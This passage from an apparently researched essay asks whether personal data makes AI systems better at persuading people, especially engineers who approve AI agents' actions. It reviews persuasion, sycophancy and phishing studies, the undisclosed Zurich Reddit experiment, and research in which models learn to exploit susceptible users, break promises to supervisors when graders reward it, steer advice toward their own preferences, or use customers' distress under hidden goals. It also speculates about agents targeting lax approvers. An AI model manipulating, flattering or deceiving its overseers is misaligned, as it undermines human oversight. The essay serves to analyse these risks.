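A model can also try to obtain a missing fact by talking to the person. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI systems, reviews two years of its experiments in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). One experiment was a guessing game, with 35 models and 5,060 conversations, in which players tried to identify a hidden personal fact. Humans succeeded 53% of the time, and the best frontier models (the most capable general systems) about 57%. Open models with further training reached up to 74%.

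How good these scores are depends on how often a blind guess would be right. A score of 53% would be barely better than chance with two equally likely answers, but excellent with ten. Comparing the players with each other is easier. If the conversations were split equally among the models, each model had at most about 145, which gives a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way. The best frontier model's lead over people is smaller than that, and the top score among many models is always partly luck. The models with further training are so far ahead that luck is unlikely to explain their lead.

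So a model does not have to be among the most capable to be good at this. A company could apparently train a modest one to sound out its staff better than the leading general systems would.

*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes the Institute's research on deceptive games with 16,000 people. Participants had an incentive to withhold information if their conversation partner was an AI, but Gausen still calls the AI systems superhuman at extracting secrets. An engineer who keeps her private doubts out of Slack might still reveal them to an agent that asks the right questions. But a player can win such a game without changing anyone's opinion, so skill at it doesn't measure persuasive power.

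### Predicting which arguments will change someone's mind

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, studied persuasion more directly by asking whether a person's past writing helps to predict which arguments will work on them. They used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes it. For each post, they collected an average of 784 earlier Reddit posts and comments by the same person.

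Most of that history is irrelevant to the argument, so the researchers trained one model to search it for relevant comments and another to turn the results into a short profile. For a post about healthcare, the first model might look for signs that the author values individual autonomy above collective benefit. An ordinary language model then read the post, the reply and the profile, and predicted whether the reply would earn a delta.

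The table shows how well three models predicted deltas with and without the profile. F1 measures yes-or-no predictions, as before. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen successful reply above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Predicting model | F1, no history | F1, with profile | AUC, no history | AUC, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
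| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.346 | 0.400 | 0.568 | 0.616 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.328 | 0.466 | 0.654 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.642 | 0.630 |

Park and colleagues emphasise the rise in F1 from 33% to 47% for the larger Llama model. AUC is a better guide for a persuader choosing between replies, because a model that predicts too few deltas can raise its F1 by predicting more of them, without ranking replies any better. The Llama model's AUC rose by only about 0.03, and GPT-4o mini's fell slightly.

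Even these small improvements may overstate what a persuader would gain. Someone's history can show that they change their mind easily or which replies persuade them. Both help with prediction, but only the second helps a persuader choose a message. Either can raise F1 and AUC when researchers score replies to many different people together.

Park and colleagues also found that a poor summary of someone's history can be worse than none. When GPT-4o mini received profiles made by three existing methods, its F1 fell from 0.25 to about 0.1. What made a profile useful depended on the topic and on the model reading it. An agent with years of an engineer's messages would face the same difficulty, since it would have to know which messages bear on the decision she is making.

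### Persuading simulated people

The most impressive figure for the value of a profile comes from *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, June 2026), a benchmark that tests ten models in a debate, a counselling session and an everyday request, such as asking for a lift to the airport. Normally, the model has to persuade a "client" without seeing the client's profile. When the researchers showed it the profile and told it to plan accordingly, its score for persuasive effect rose by 18.24% on average.

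However, a language model, DeepSeek-v3.2, plays the clients according to written profiles and also judges whether the persuasion worked. The average score it gave in debates without a profile was about 4.9 on a nine-point scale, so the improvement is roughly 0.9 points.

The benchmark includes a form of false targeting. Inaccurate profiles made little difference to the scores, which suggests that the improvement came from correct information and not just from the instruction to plan. But the test is unusually favourable to personal data, because the persuader reads the same profile that the client acts out and so knows the instructions that produce the client's answers. No description of a real engineer would determine her answers in this way.

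Han and colleagues checked how realistic the simulation was. Five people held 50 conversations with one model, and the researchers then repeated these with simulated clients based on the participants' self-descriptions. Persuasion scores from the real and simulated conversations correlated at 0.45, a moderate match. This supports using simulated clients for rough comparisons between models. It does not show that a profile would help a model persuade the five people, because the check did not compare models with and without their profiles.

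In longer debates, the models' persuasion scores kept rising after their personalisation scores had stopped, especially for the stronger models. This fits the experiments on real people, where a persuader in the British conversations could also gain by supplying more information.

### Five days of advice

Repeated contact could help a persuader in ways that one conversation cannot, for instance by building trust or encouraging people to reveal more. Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* tested some of these possibilities in a randomised trial. For five days in a row, 992 participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing personal relationships with a chatbot. In the control condition, the chatbot had no record of earlier conversations. In the memory condition, it received summaries of those conversations. In the survey condition, it received a description based on a long questionnaire about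 the participant's background, psychology, life events and hobbies.

This profile is richer than those used in most of the persuasion experiments, and it combines demographic with psychological data, as Teeny and Matz recommended. Participants rated both personalised chatbots as much more personalised than the control. Yet most changes over the five days happened in every condition, whether or not the chatbot had information about the participants. People felt closer to it each day, found it more useful and competent, and said they were more willing to take its advice.

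The table shows differences from the control condition in standard deviations. An asterisk marks differences with a p-value below 0.05. All the marked results are exploratory and uncorrected for the number of comparisons, so some may be due to chance.

| Outcome | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot, five-day average | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| Readiness to take its advice, first day | −0.35* | −0.41* |
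| Impossible suggestions accepted, last day | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted, last day | +0.17* | +0.10 |
| Belief that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable, last day | −0.23* | −0.16* |

On the first day, both personalised chatbots made people less ready to take advice. The researchers suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them before building any rapport. That could explain the result in the survey condition, but the chatbot with memory had nothing stored yet. It differed from the control only in its instructions on how to personalise, which may themselves have made its advice less welcome.

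Readiness to take advice then rose faster in the survey condition than in the control. Projecting the two trends forward would leave about half of the initial gap on the fifth day. The survey chatbot might have overtaken the control in a longer trial, but over these five days there is no sign that information about a person made the chatbot's advice more acceptable.

The last day's task is closer to what overseers do. The chatbot suggested alternative uses for a household object, and participants decided which suggestions to accept, believing that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Those who had used the chatbot with memory accepted an average of about 0.5 more plausible suggestions than the control group, but not significantly more impossible ones.

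Accepting more good suggestions is not over-reliance. If the result holds up, memory made people more receptive without making them noticeably more careless. But this is weak reassurance. The 95% interval for accepted impossible suggestions runs from about 0.3 fewer to 0.5 more, so bad approvals could have risen as much as good ones.

Memory may also have led people to disclose more. The researchers counted personal disclosures in the conversations, and the number rose each day in every condition, but faster with memory. The average count over the trial was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Participants did not report having been more open, so they may not have noticed. If this effect is real, people gradually tell more to a system that remembers them, and an overseer may misjudge how much she has told it.

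The chatbot's task was to give advice rather than argue for a particular view, so the trial cannot show how much memory would help a model that was trying to persuade. The researchers also designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations. The gain in the British conversations was about 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations, assuming ratings have a standard deviation of 15 to 25 points, which is far too small for this trial to detect. Finally, the researchers told the chatbot not to speculate about participants beyond the information it had. They note that inferred traits, or richer sources such as email archives and calendars, might have different effects.

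### Four weeks and attachment

In a four-week study of about 2,000 British adults, the AI Security Institute examined how people become attached to an AI system. (Gausen, presenting the research, put the number of participants at 3,500.) The researchers varied how much contact people had with a model and how strongly it sought a relationship with them. They controlled the relationship-seeking with steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity while it runs.

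Over the month, people increasingly wanted the AI's company but enjoyed it less. They became most attached to models whose relationship-seeking behavior was moderate rather than strongest. Emotional conversations lifted people's mood at first but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit.

Personal data had a smaller effect. According to *Tailored to you*, the researchers also varied whether the model could access the person's earlier chats. Access had no effect on how engaging or likeable people found the model, or on their social and emotional health, but it made them more likely to see the model as a friend than as a tool.

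An engineer who thinks of an agent as a friend may well give it the benefit of the doubt, so a long shared history could make the agent more persuasive. This link between friendship and persuasion is a guess, because the four-week results concern attachment and wellbeing, and people can be very fond of someone whose judgement they don't trust. Attachment to most workplace agents may also be weaker, since their work rarely calls for building a relationship.

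### Whether knowing a person makes a model agree with them

Personal data can also change what the model says. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy or balance. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether sycophancy gets worse when a model has more information about the user. They gave 13 models the same questions with no personal data, with a profile of ten attributes, with passages from earlier conversations, or with both the profile and the passages.

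Some questions used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. These tested whether the model would tell users who were clearly at fault that they had done nothing wrong. Other questions tested whether the model drifted towards the user's known preferences when a neutral answer was appropriate. On average, personal data made sycophancy 61.7% worse.

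This figure is a change in scores, mostly assigned by a language model acting as judge, and does not mean that models flattered users in 61.7% of cases. The remembered conversations were synthetic, and the researchers wrote them as bait. Each was close to the question in subject but contained nothing that helped answer it. Ordinary histories might have a weaker effect, but this design makes the result easier to interpret because nothing in the conversations justified a different answer. Wang and colleagues also cite a study with human participants by Jain and colleagues, which found more sycophancy when models had the context of earlier interactions.

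Agreeing with someone can influence what they do. *Tailored to you* cites experiments in which sycophantic advice made people less inclined to behave considerately in conflicts with others. Suppose an engineer has often complained in Slack that her team tests too much. An agent that knows this might play down a missing test when it asks for her approval. She would be more likely to approve, even though the agent had not changed her mind about anything.

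The persuasion experiments could easily miss this effect. In nearly all of them, the researchers chose a position and told the model to argue for it, often against the participant's view, so it could not succeed by agreeing. By contrast, a workplace agent often decides both what to propose and which risks to mention. It may also tell an engineer what she wants to hear, without any aim of its own, because its training rewarded answers that users liked.

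Wang and colleagues found a related problem with open-ended advice, where personalised answers more often left out options useful to the person, a deterioration of 41.7% on average. This matters for approvals because an engineer can reject a bad plan that an agent shows her, but she may never learn of a better plan that the agent left out because it predicted she would dislike it.

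## Evidence from advertising, online forums and phishing

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to read a message or talk to a chatbot. Outside a study, a message competes with everything else on the screen, and people can ignore it. Field studies test personalisation under these conditions and record behaviour, such as clicks or votes. But researchers often cannot decide who sees which message (the main criticism of the 2017 Facebook experiments), and they rarely learn what people thought of the messages.

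### AI-written adverts in live delivery

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, ran AI-written adverts on Meta's platforms for a newspaper's travel article. The adverts targeted four British groups separately: women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 or over. Each group's adverts came in five versions. One had only an image, one had a generic text, and three had personalised texts. Of the personalised versions, one adapted the language to the group's members, one added themes associated with them, and one picked out details of the article likely to interest them.

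Each version reached about 480 to 820 people over three days. The table shows the percentage who engaged with it, for example by liking, sharing or commenting.

| Version | Women | Men | 18–24 | 55+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 26 | 21 | 24 | 13 |
| Generic text | 21 | 22 | 20 | 19 |
| Adapted language | 27 | 20 | 26 | 14 |
| Added themes | 26 | 24 | 22 | 20 |
| Selected details | 25 | 21 | 21 | 19 |

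None of the three kinds of personalisation had a significant overall effect. The only significant effect within a particular group was that adapting the language lowered engagement among older adults. In three of the four groups, the image did about as well without any text as with generic text, so the wording may have mattered too little for tailoring to make much difference.

However, the test was too small to rule out a modest gain. Averaged over the four groups, about 22% of people engaged with a personalised advert and 20.5% with the generic one. A rough 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published figures, runs from −0.4 to +3.4 points, and a rise of 3 points would matter to an advertiser.

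Personalised adverts generally cost the advertiser less. Among young adults, each interaction cost €0.10 with adapted language and €0.13 with the generic text. In every group, at least one of the three personalised versions cost less than the generic one, although with three versions, one will often be cheaper by chance. El Fraihi and colleagues conclude that Meta's delivery system favours personalised adverts even when people do not engage with them more.

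To test whether an advert's wording affects who sees it, they then removed all restrictions on the audience and let Meta's algorithm choose. With only an image, 62.7% of the people reached were men. Adding language adapted to women cut this to 54.4%. Highlighting details chosen for young adults raised their share from 40.9% to 49.1%. But the share of older adults fell from 14.1% with the image alone to about 8% when the text used language or themes meant for them.

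Meta's algorithm also influenced who saw each version in the engagement test, so differences in engagement may reflect the audience as well as the text. El Fraihi and colleagues therefore do not treat their engagement figures as estimates of how much personalisation persuades an individual.

They also showed the texts to 800 survey participants, 200 from each group. Men, women and young adults most often chose the generic text as the most appealing and the one they would be most likely to engage with. But in live delivery, the generic text had the lowest engagement of the five versions among women and young adults. Older adults thought that people like them would prefer the adapted language, the one version that significantly lowered their engagement. If anything, the survey ratings favoured the generic text, although people often suspect such ratings of overstating the benefits of personalisation.

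### Choosing the audience or changing the message

A targeted campaign can work because of who receives it, even if it does not personalise its message. A study of voter suppression shows how hard it is to separate the effect of choosing the audience from the effect of personalising the message.

*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) examines adverts meant to keep Americans from voting in the 2016 presidential election. About 13,500 volunteers installed an app that recorded the adverts they saw during the last six weeks of the campaign, and the researchers matched these records with official data on who voted. The adverts went disproportionately to non-white voters in majority-minority counties in battleground states.

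Kim and colleagues found that turnout was 65.9% among people who had seen a suppression advert and 67.8% among those who had not, after weighting the two groups to be alike on 35 characteristics. The gap was 17.3 points among the most heavily targeted voters.

The study is observational, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. Turnout was also not significantly lower than among people who had seen only other political adverts or none at all. The subgroup estimates are imprecise, and 17 points would be an extraordinarily large effect for online adverts.

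Even if the estimates are right, they do not show that tailored wording kept people from voting. Kim and colleagues compared people who saw suppression adverts with people who did not. To isolate the effect of tailoring, researchers would have to show some of the targeted voters a tailored advert and others a generic appeal not to vote. Almost any such appeal may work better on people who already doubt that either party represents them, in which case the campaign gained by finding those people rather than by tailoring the wording to them.

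An agent could gain in the same way if any one of several engineers can approve its request. It could use their messages to find the one who checks least carefully, and send that person the same text it would have sent any of them.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a field experiment that made a better comparison but was much less ethical. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used AI-run accounts, without telling the forum's members, to reply to posts on r/ChangeMyView, where people award a delta to a comment that changes their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their preliminary write-up, describes three randomly assigned conditions.

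In the generic condition, the models received only the post's title and text. In the personalised condition, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. In the third condition, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas imitated the community's style. The human baseline comes from ordinary users' direct replies.

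| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The first two conditions both far outperformed the human baseline, but the personal attributes added only 1.2 points. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the 95% interval for that gain runs from roughly −7 to +10 points. The gain raises the odds by about 9%, with an interval from a 40% fall to a 90% rise. That interval includes the 49% increase in Salvi and colleagues' debates, so the two results do not conflict.

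Even in the generic condition, the models could respond to each person's own reasons, because people on this forum explain their views and reasoning at length. The experiment therefore measured how much a handful of inferred traits add when a persuader already has someone's own account of what they think. In the British conversations, too, extra data added little to what people revealed by talking.

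The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the moderators objected because members had not consented and the accounts had used false identities. One account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and a third as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible.

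The moderators found the personalised condition especially invasive. The Decoder reports in *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* that they also complained that the researchers had moved towards personalisation without a further ethical review. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but it called the risks minimal and thought that suppressing publication would be disproportionate to the value of the findings. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, Reddit announced "formal legal demands" against the researchers. The researchers then abandoned the study and withdrew public access to the write-up.

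The researchers withdrew these results for ethical reasons, which cast no particular doubt on the numbers. They had registered their plan in advance, and the write-up gives the design and the intervals. But it is only a short abstract, written while the experiment was still running, and other researchers cannot check the data. The abstract includes no direct test of personalised against generic comments and no measure of how accurate the inferred traits were.

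The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the rest had since been deleted. This also biases the comparison if people were more likely to delete a post after one kind of reply than after another. The near tie is reasonable evidence against a very large gain from inferred demographics in this setting, but it is too weak to support a precise figure.

Linch argues that the lying makes the experiment more realistic, because an AI system that persuades people for harmful ends would probably lie too. That is a fair point about total persuasive power, but the measured gain from personalisation also depends on whether the accounts lied equally often in both conditions, which the write-up does not report. An identity invented to suit the reader would be both tailoring and deception.

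### Phishing emails

Phishing is the clearest case in which personal data seems to add a lot to persuasion. A phishing email poses as a legitimate message to get the recipient to click a link or reveal information. Spear phishing is phishing personalised to the recipient.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran the largest comparison as part of a university's security training, with 7,741 recipients. AI-personalised emails had a click rate of 10.0%, against 3.7% for a generic email written by AI and 4.1% for one written by people. Emails that an expert personalised by hand had a much higher click rate, 24.2%, although only 99 of them were delivered.

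The two groups of recipients were not comparable, so the nearly threefold difference does not measure the effect of personalisation alone. The researchers could personalise emails only for people with some public information online, and most of the generic emails went to people with none, who clicked less often. A fairer comparison is between people with similar amounts of public information.

| Public information | AI-personalised | Generic, by AI | Generic, by people |
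|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Moderate | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Extensive | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Average | 10.4% | 6.8% | 4.9% |

On this basis, personalised emails had about 1.5 times the click rate of the AI's generic email and 2.1 times that of the human-written generic one. The figures for the generic emails are rough because, judging by the overall click rates, at most a few hundred recipients of each fell into these three groups. The generic emails may also have been easy to outperform, since the human-written one closely resembled messages from earlier training, which staff may have learned to recognise, and the AI's was about a different subject from the personalised emails.

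More information did not help the AI. Among people with an extensive public profile, personalisation raised the click rate of the AI's generic email by less than one percentage point, compared with about five points among the rest. Czybik and colleagues found that when the AI had more material, it paraphrased more and included fewer concrete details. The expert had the same information and a few minutes per person, yet achieved more than twice the AI's click rate, so the problem was apparently how the model used the information.

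Newer models may make better use of personal data. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, an account from the institute where some of the researchers work, notes that the study used only small models run on local hardware, and that recipients had received security training and knew a study was under way. Click rates could therefore be higher elsewhere, but the gap between personalised and generic emails would not necessarily be wider.

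Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, found that AI matched human experts. Click rates were 54% for emails personalised by AI, 54% for those by human experts and 56% for those by AI with human help, against 12% in the control group. But the experiment had only 101 participants in four groups, and no group received the best generic email the same AI could write, so the rise from 12% to 54% combines the effect of personal data with that of any other difference in quality.

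Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, varied the amount of workplace information in smaller steps. They asked 180 American workers to judge emails, after telling them that the emails were simulated phishing. At the lowest of four levels, the researchers gave GPT-4o only the person's place of work. At the highest, they also gave it information about the person's job, a colleague and a shared project.

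Each step up raised ratings of how convincing an email was by 2.40 points out of 100 and the odds that people intended to click by 28%. Over all three steps, ratings rose by about 7 points and the odds roughly doubled. The political experiments found no such steady rise, and in Hackenburg and Margetts's messages additional attributes made no reliable difference. However, the email study and theirs measured different things, and people who know that an email is fake may not judge it as they would in their inbox.

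### Why a request that must look authentic is different

A writer without personal data can still argue well for sanctions on China, because the argument can use the same evidence for every reader. Someone who receives an unexpected request at work must also decide whether it really comes from the person or department it names. Details that only a real colleague would be likely to know are evidence that it does. In a conversation about policy, a longer or better general argument seems to replace most of what personal data could add, but it cannot replace these details in a work request.

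Errors matter more in phishing for the same reason. An argument that slightly misjudges a reader's values may still be a good argument, but a wrong detail about the reader's job is evidence that an email came from a stranger. Participants in Francia and colleagues' survey said that details that fitted their role and routine made an email more believable, while details that were wrong, vague or unsuited to the channel made them suspicious.

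Much of the gain in phishing therefore comes from impersonating someone more convincingly. This is less useful to a genuine workplace agent, because the engineer already knows which system is asking for her approval. The phishing results would apply more directly if the agent deceived her by posing as a colleague. But context can also make an honest request more credible. If the agent correctly describes how its change would affect the service that failed in the spring, she has some reason to think it understands what it is changing.

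### Why laboratory effects are hard to find in the world

In autumn 2026, several commentators doubted that AI's persuasiveness in the laboratory carries over to the outside world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in that year's American midterm elections and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet Republicans did worse than the polls had predicted. When one campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, only 1.7% replied. Covert foreign campaigns that used ChatGPT also drew small audiences.

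Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments give the AI people's attention and trust, which it would otherwise have to earn. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also considers getting attention the hard part, and adds that personalisation had little effect in the largest study. Linch rates current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined, and gives more weight to AI's limited visible impact than to the experiments.

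The election results are weak evidence by themselves, because many things decide an election and an effect of one or two percentage points would be too small to detect in the totals. An AI-generated video advert is also unlike the long conversations in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters. The low reply rate is more informative, because it shows that the chatbots lost most of their potential influence when people didn't reply.

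Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, build this into their estimates by separating whether people receive a message from whether they then accept it. The total effect is roughly the share of people who receive the message multiplied by its average effect on them. Simon reports their estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, once the cost of reaching people is included, against $100 with traditional campaigning, which is a moderate improvement.

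Personal data could help at either step. If it doubled the reply rate from 1.7% to 3.4%, and the extra people who replied were as persuadable as the rest, it would double a campaign's total effect. At the second step, the 0.43 points it added in the British conversations would increase the effect by only about 5%. Personalised adverts are cheaper to deliver and personalised phishing gets more clicks, which suggests that personal data is more useful at the first step, although phishing also depends on passing as a trusted sender.

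An engineer who oversees an AI agent has to deal with its requests as part of her job, so the agent starts with the attention that campaigns struggle to get. This removes one of the main reasons to expect persuasion to be weaker outside the laboratory. It also removes much of the benefit that personal data seems to bring in the field, so the data would mainly affect whether she accepts what she reads.

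At that second step, an agent may be able to change what it proposes, which the experiments rarely let their chatbots do. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people is to find an action that is in their interest as well as the persuader's, and then show them why. Knowing what someone needs would help the persuader find such an action. After reading the engineer's messages, the agent might propose a smaller change that she has good reason to approve, when even the best argument for the original change would have failed.

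## Studies and case reports about people who rate, test or supervise AI

Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment that randomly gave or denied an AI system access to personal data about its overseers. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes AI systems persuading their overseers as a subject "not yet systematically studied" and proposes experiments with human participants as future work.

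So far, eight researchers have given estimates. In one scenario, an engineer has to decide whether to accept a code change that contains a security flaw. The researchers estimated how much more likely a bad decision would be if the AI were secretly pursuing its own aims. Their answers ranged from less than 5 percentage points to more than 30. These are guesses about the AI's total persuasive power, and nobody estimated how much of it would depend on what the AI knew about the engineer.

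### Training on people's approval

If a model trained on ratings has information about the person rating it, training will reinforce any use of that information that raises the rating. This can happen even if the model has no aim of its own.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users played by another language model. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist and received a short description of each user's character. Some users were easily led and rewarded the model for endorsing harmful habits, such as drug use. The others rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to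 do this when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

The researchers designed the susceptible users to reward bad advice, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such feedback, not how many real people would give it. The conclusion is also more limited for paid raters because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will score its answer and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. They cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions. That experiment shows that models can learn to win over real raters without personal data, but it could not show how much personal data would add.

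Raters who talk to the model are an exception, because they reveal something about themselves in the conversation. An agent inside a company could be another. If the company trained the agent on which of its requests engineers approved, and the agent could read those engineers' Slack messages when it wrote the requests, it would have both the feedback and the personal data, like the model in the therapy setting.

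### Stated traits and traits a model has to infer

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated the test with 11 models and a different training method. Whether larger models were more or less likely to exploit susceptible users depended on the setting. In the therapy setting they did so less, with a rank correlation between size and exploitation of −0.84 (on a scale from −1 to 1). The correlation was +0.81 when a general-purpose chatbot gave advice about risky behaviour and +0.72 in conversations about politics.

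The therapy setting differed from the general advice setting in two ways that mattered. It cast the model as a therapist and described the user's susceptibility in words, whereas in the general advice setting the model had to infer from someone's writing style that they wanted validation. When Eshuijs and colleagues told the general chatbot that it was a therapist, larger models no longer exploited people more than smaller ones did. The pattern came close to that of the therapy setting only when the researchers also added the written descriptions and removed the clues in the writing style.

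Their explanation is that larger models respond more cautiously to an explicit warning that someone is vulnerable, but are also better at picking up subtle signs of what a person wants to hear. An engineer's messages contain these subtle signs but no explicit warning that she is easily persuaded. However, the largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than today's leading systems have, and the users were again simulated.

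*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest controlled comparison of training with and without information about a judge. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to be empathetic in conversations with simulated users, whose emotional reactions served as the reward. Some of the users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. In most training runs, the model had no information about which users these were. In others, it was given each user's goal, or the user stated it.

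The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, half of them by people whom the forum had judged to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of the people at fault that they were not in the wrong. When users' goals were hidden during training, this share rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers. The model still distinguished between people who were at fault and people who were not, but it became more lenient toward both groups. The share of people at fault whom it excused rose almost as much among those who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong (11 points) as among those who did not ask (13 points).

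By contrast, models that had known people's goals during training sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not those people were at fault. They excused the faults of people with other goals less often than before training, by 5 to 31 points according to one of the two AI judges that labelled the replies.

Information about the judges mainly changed who received the flattery. Without it, a model learned to please everyone a little more, including people who wanted the truth. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the models took someone's side, not how satisfied that person was, so the comparison does not show how much the information increased approval. The models told validation-seekers what they already wanted to hear, without changing anyone's mind. Models with a memory of their users similarly become more sycophantic.

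In the runs with hidden goals, a user's opening message only weakly predicted what the user wanted, with a balanced accuracy of 0.63 compared with 0.5 for guessing. A long record of an engineer's messages might predict what she wants much better. Training could then teach an agent to flatter her in particular, but no one has tested this with real messages.

Some evidence suggests that real users' feedback can reward flattery. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper by the developers of a commercial chatbot, reports that people typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Partly for this reason, the developers decided not to train the chatbot directly on predicted thumbs-ups. The finding concerns users in general and does not show that the chatbot learned to treat individuals differently.

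### Siding with an automated grader

In training, a model's answers are often scored by a program called a grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examined whether OpenAI's o3 was learning to do what users and developers wanted or what its grader rewarded. The grader usually rewards what users and developers want, so it is hard to tell which one a model is following.

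The researchers took an early and a late version of o3 from a single training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences swapped. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

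| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The model's belief about what the grader rewarded changed how often it broke the promise by 16 points early in training and 78 points later. The late version had broken the promise about as often before it learned anything from the documents as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, so that belief added almost nothing. Nearly all of the 78-point difference came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which made the model break the promise less often.

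Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions more often followed the grader's preference over the user's or the developer's. When the documents described a conflict between users' and developers' preferences instead, behaviour changed comparatively little over the training run.

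These results are only indirect evidence about persuasion with personal data, because the models had information about a scoring process, not a person, and used it to decide what to do. The results suggest that training can make a model more responsive to what its judge rewards. If the judge is an engineer, her messages are an obvious source of information about what she rewards. However, the results come from one training run, and a version that has had safety training may behave differently.

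### Steering people without instructions to do so

An AI system that nobody has told to persuade its overseers may have no reason to try. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have preferences of their own, which could give them a reason, in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study from the AI Security Institute (AISI).

In one study, five leading models expressed consistent preferences when asked in two different ways. The models then gave donation advice to simulated users whose priorities either matched the model's preferences or conflicted with them. All five models gave advice in line with their own preferences, although nobody had told them to.

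Preferences had much less influence on the models' other work. On a test of yes-or-no questions, two models were more accurate by less than one percentage point when the task involved something they preferred. One showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant difference. The researchers found no effect on complex tasks that the models carried out as agents. A workplace agent might therefore write equally good code whatever it prefers, but still lean towards its preferred option when an engineer asks which of two plans to approve.

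The models had some personal information, namely each user's priorities. But the study tested whether the models' preferences predicted their advice, not whether the models used those priorities to make the advice more convincing.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer assistants for fictional companies. In one example, an airline passenger choosing between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund mentions that money is extremely tight. With no instructions about what to recommend, the model chose the refund 20 times out of 20. When the airline gave it hidden instructions to promote the voucher, it cited the passenger's money problems as a reason to take the voucher.

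Across nine open models, a hidden sales goal increased the use of a customer's situation as a selling point by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who were short of money than for those who said money was not an issue. For customers who said they were anxious, the extra increase was 6.7 points. Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or money trouble in this way, even though the basic instruction only named the option to promote. GPT-6.1-sol was an exception and hardly promoted the company's option.

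Models with a goal will therefore often use a personal fact that someone has just mentioned, but using it does not make the argument persuasive. A passenger who is short of money has a good reason to take the larger sum, and might notice that the advice makes no sense. Jiang and colleagues measured only what the models wrote, with no real customers to accept or reject it.

### The engineer who believed LaMDA was sentient

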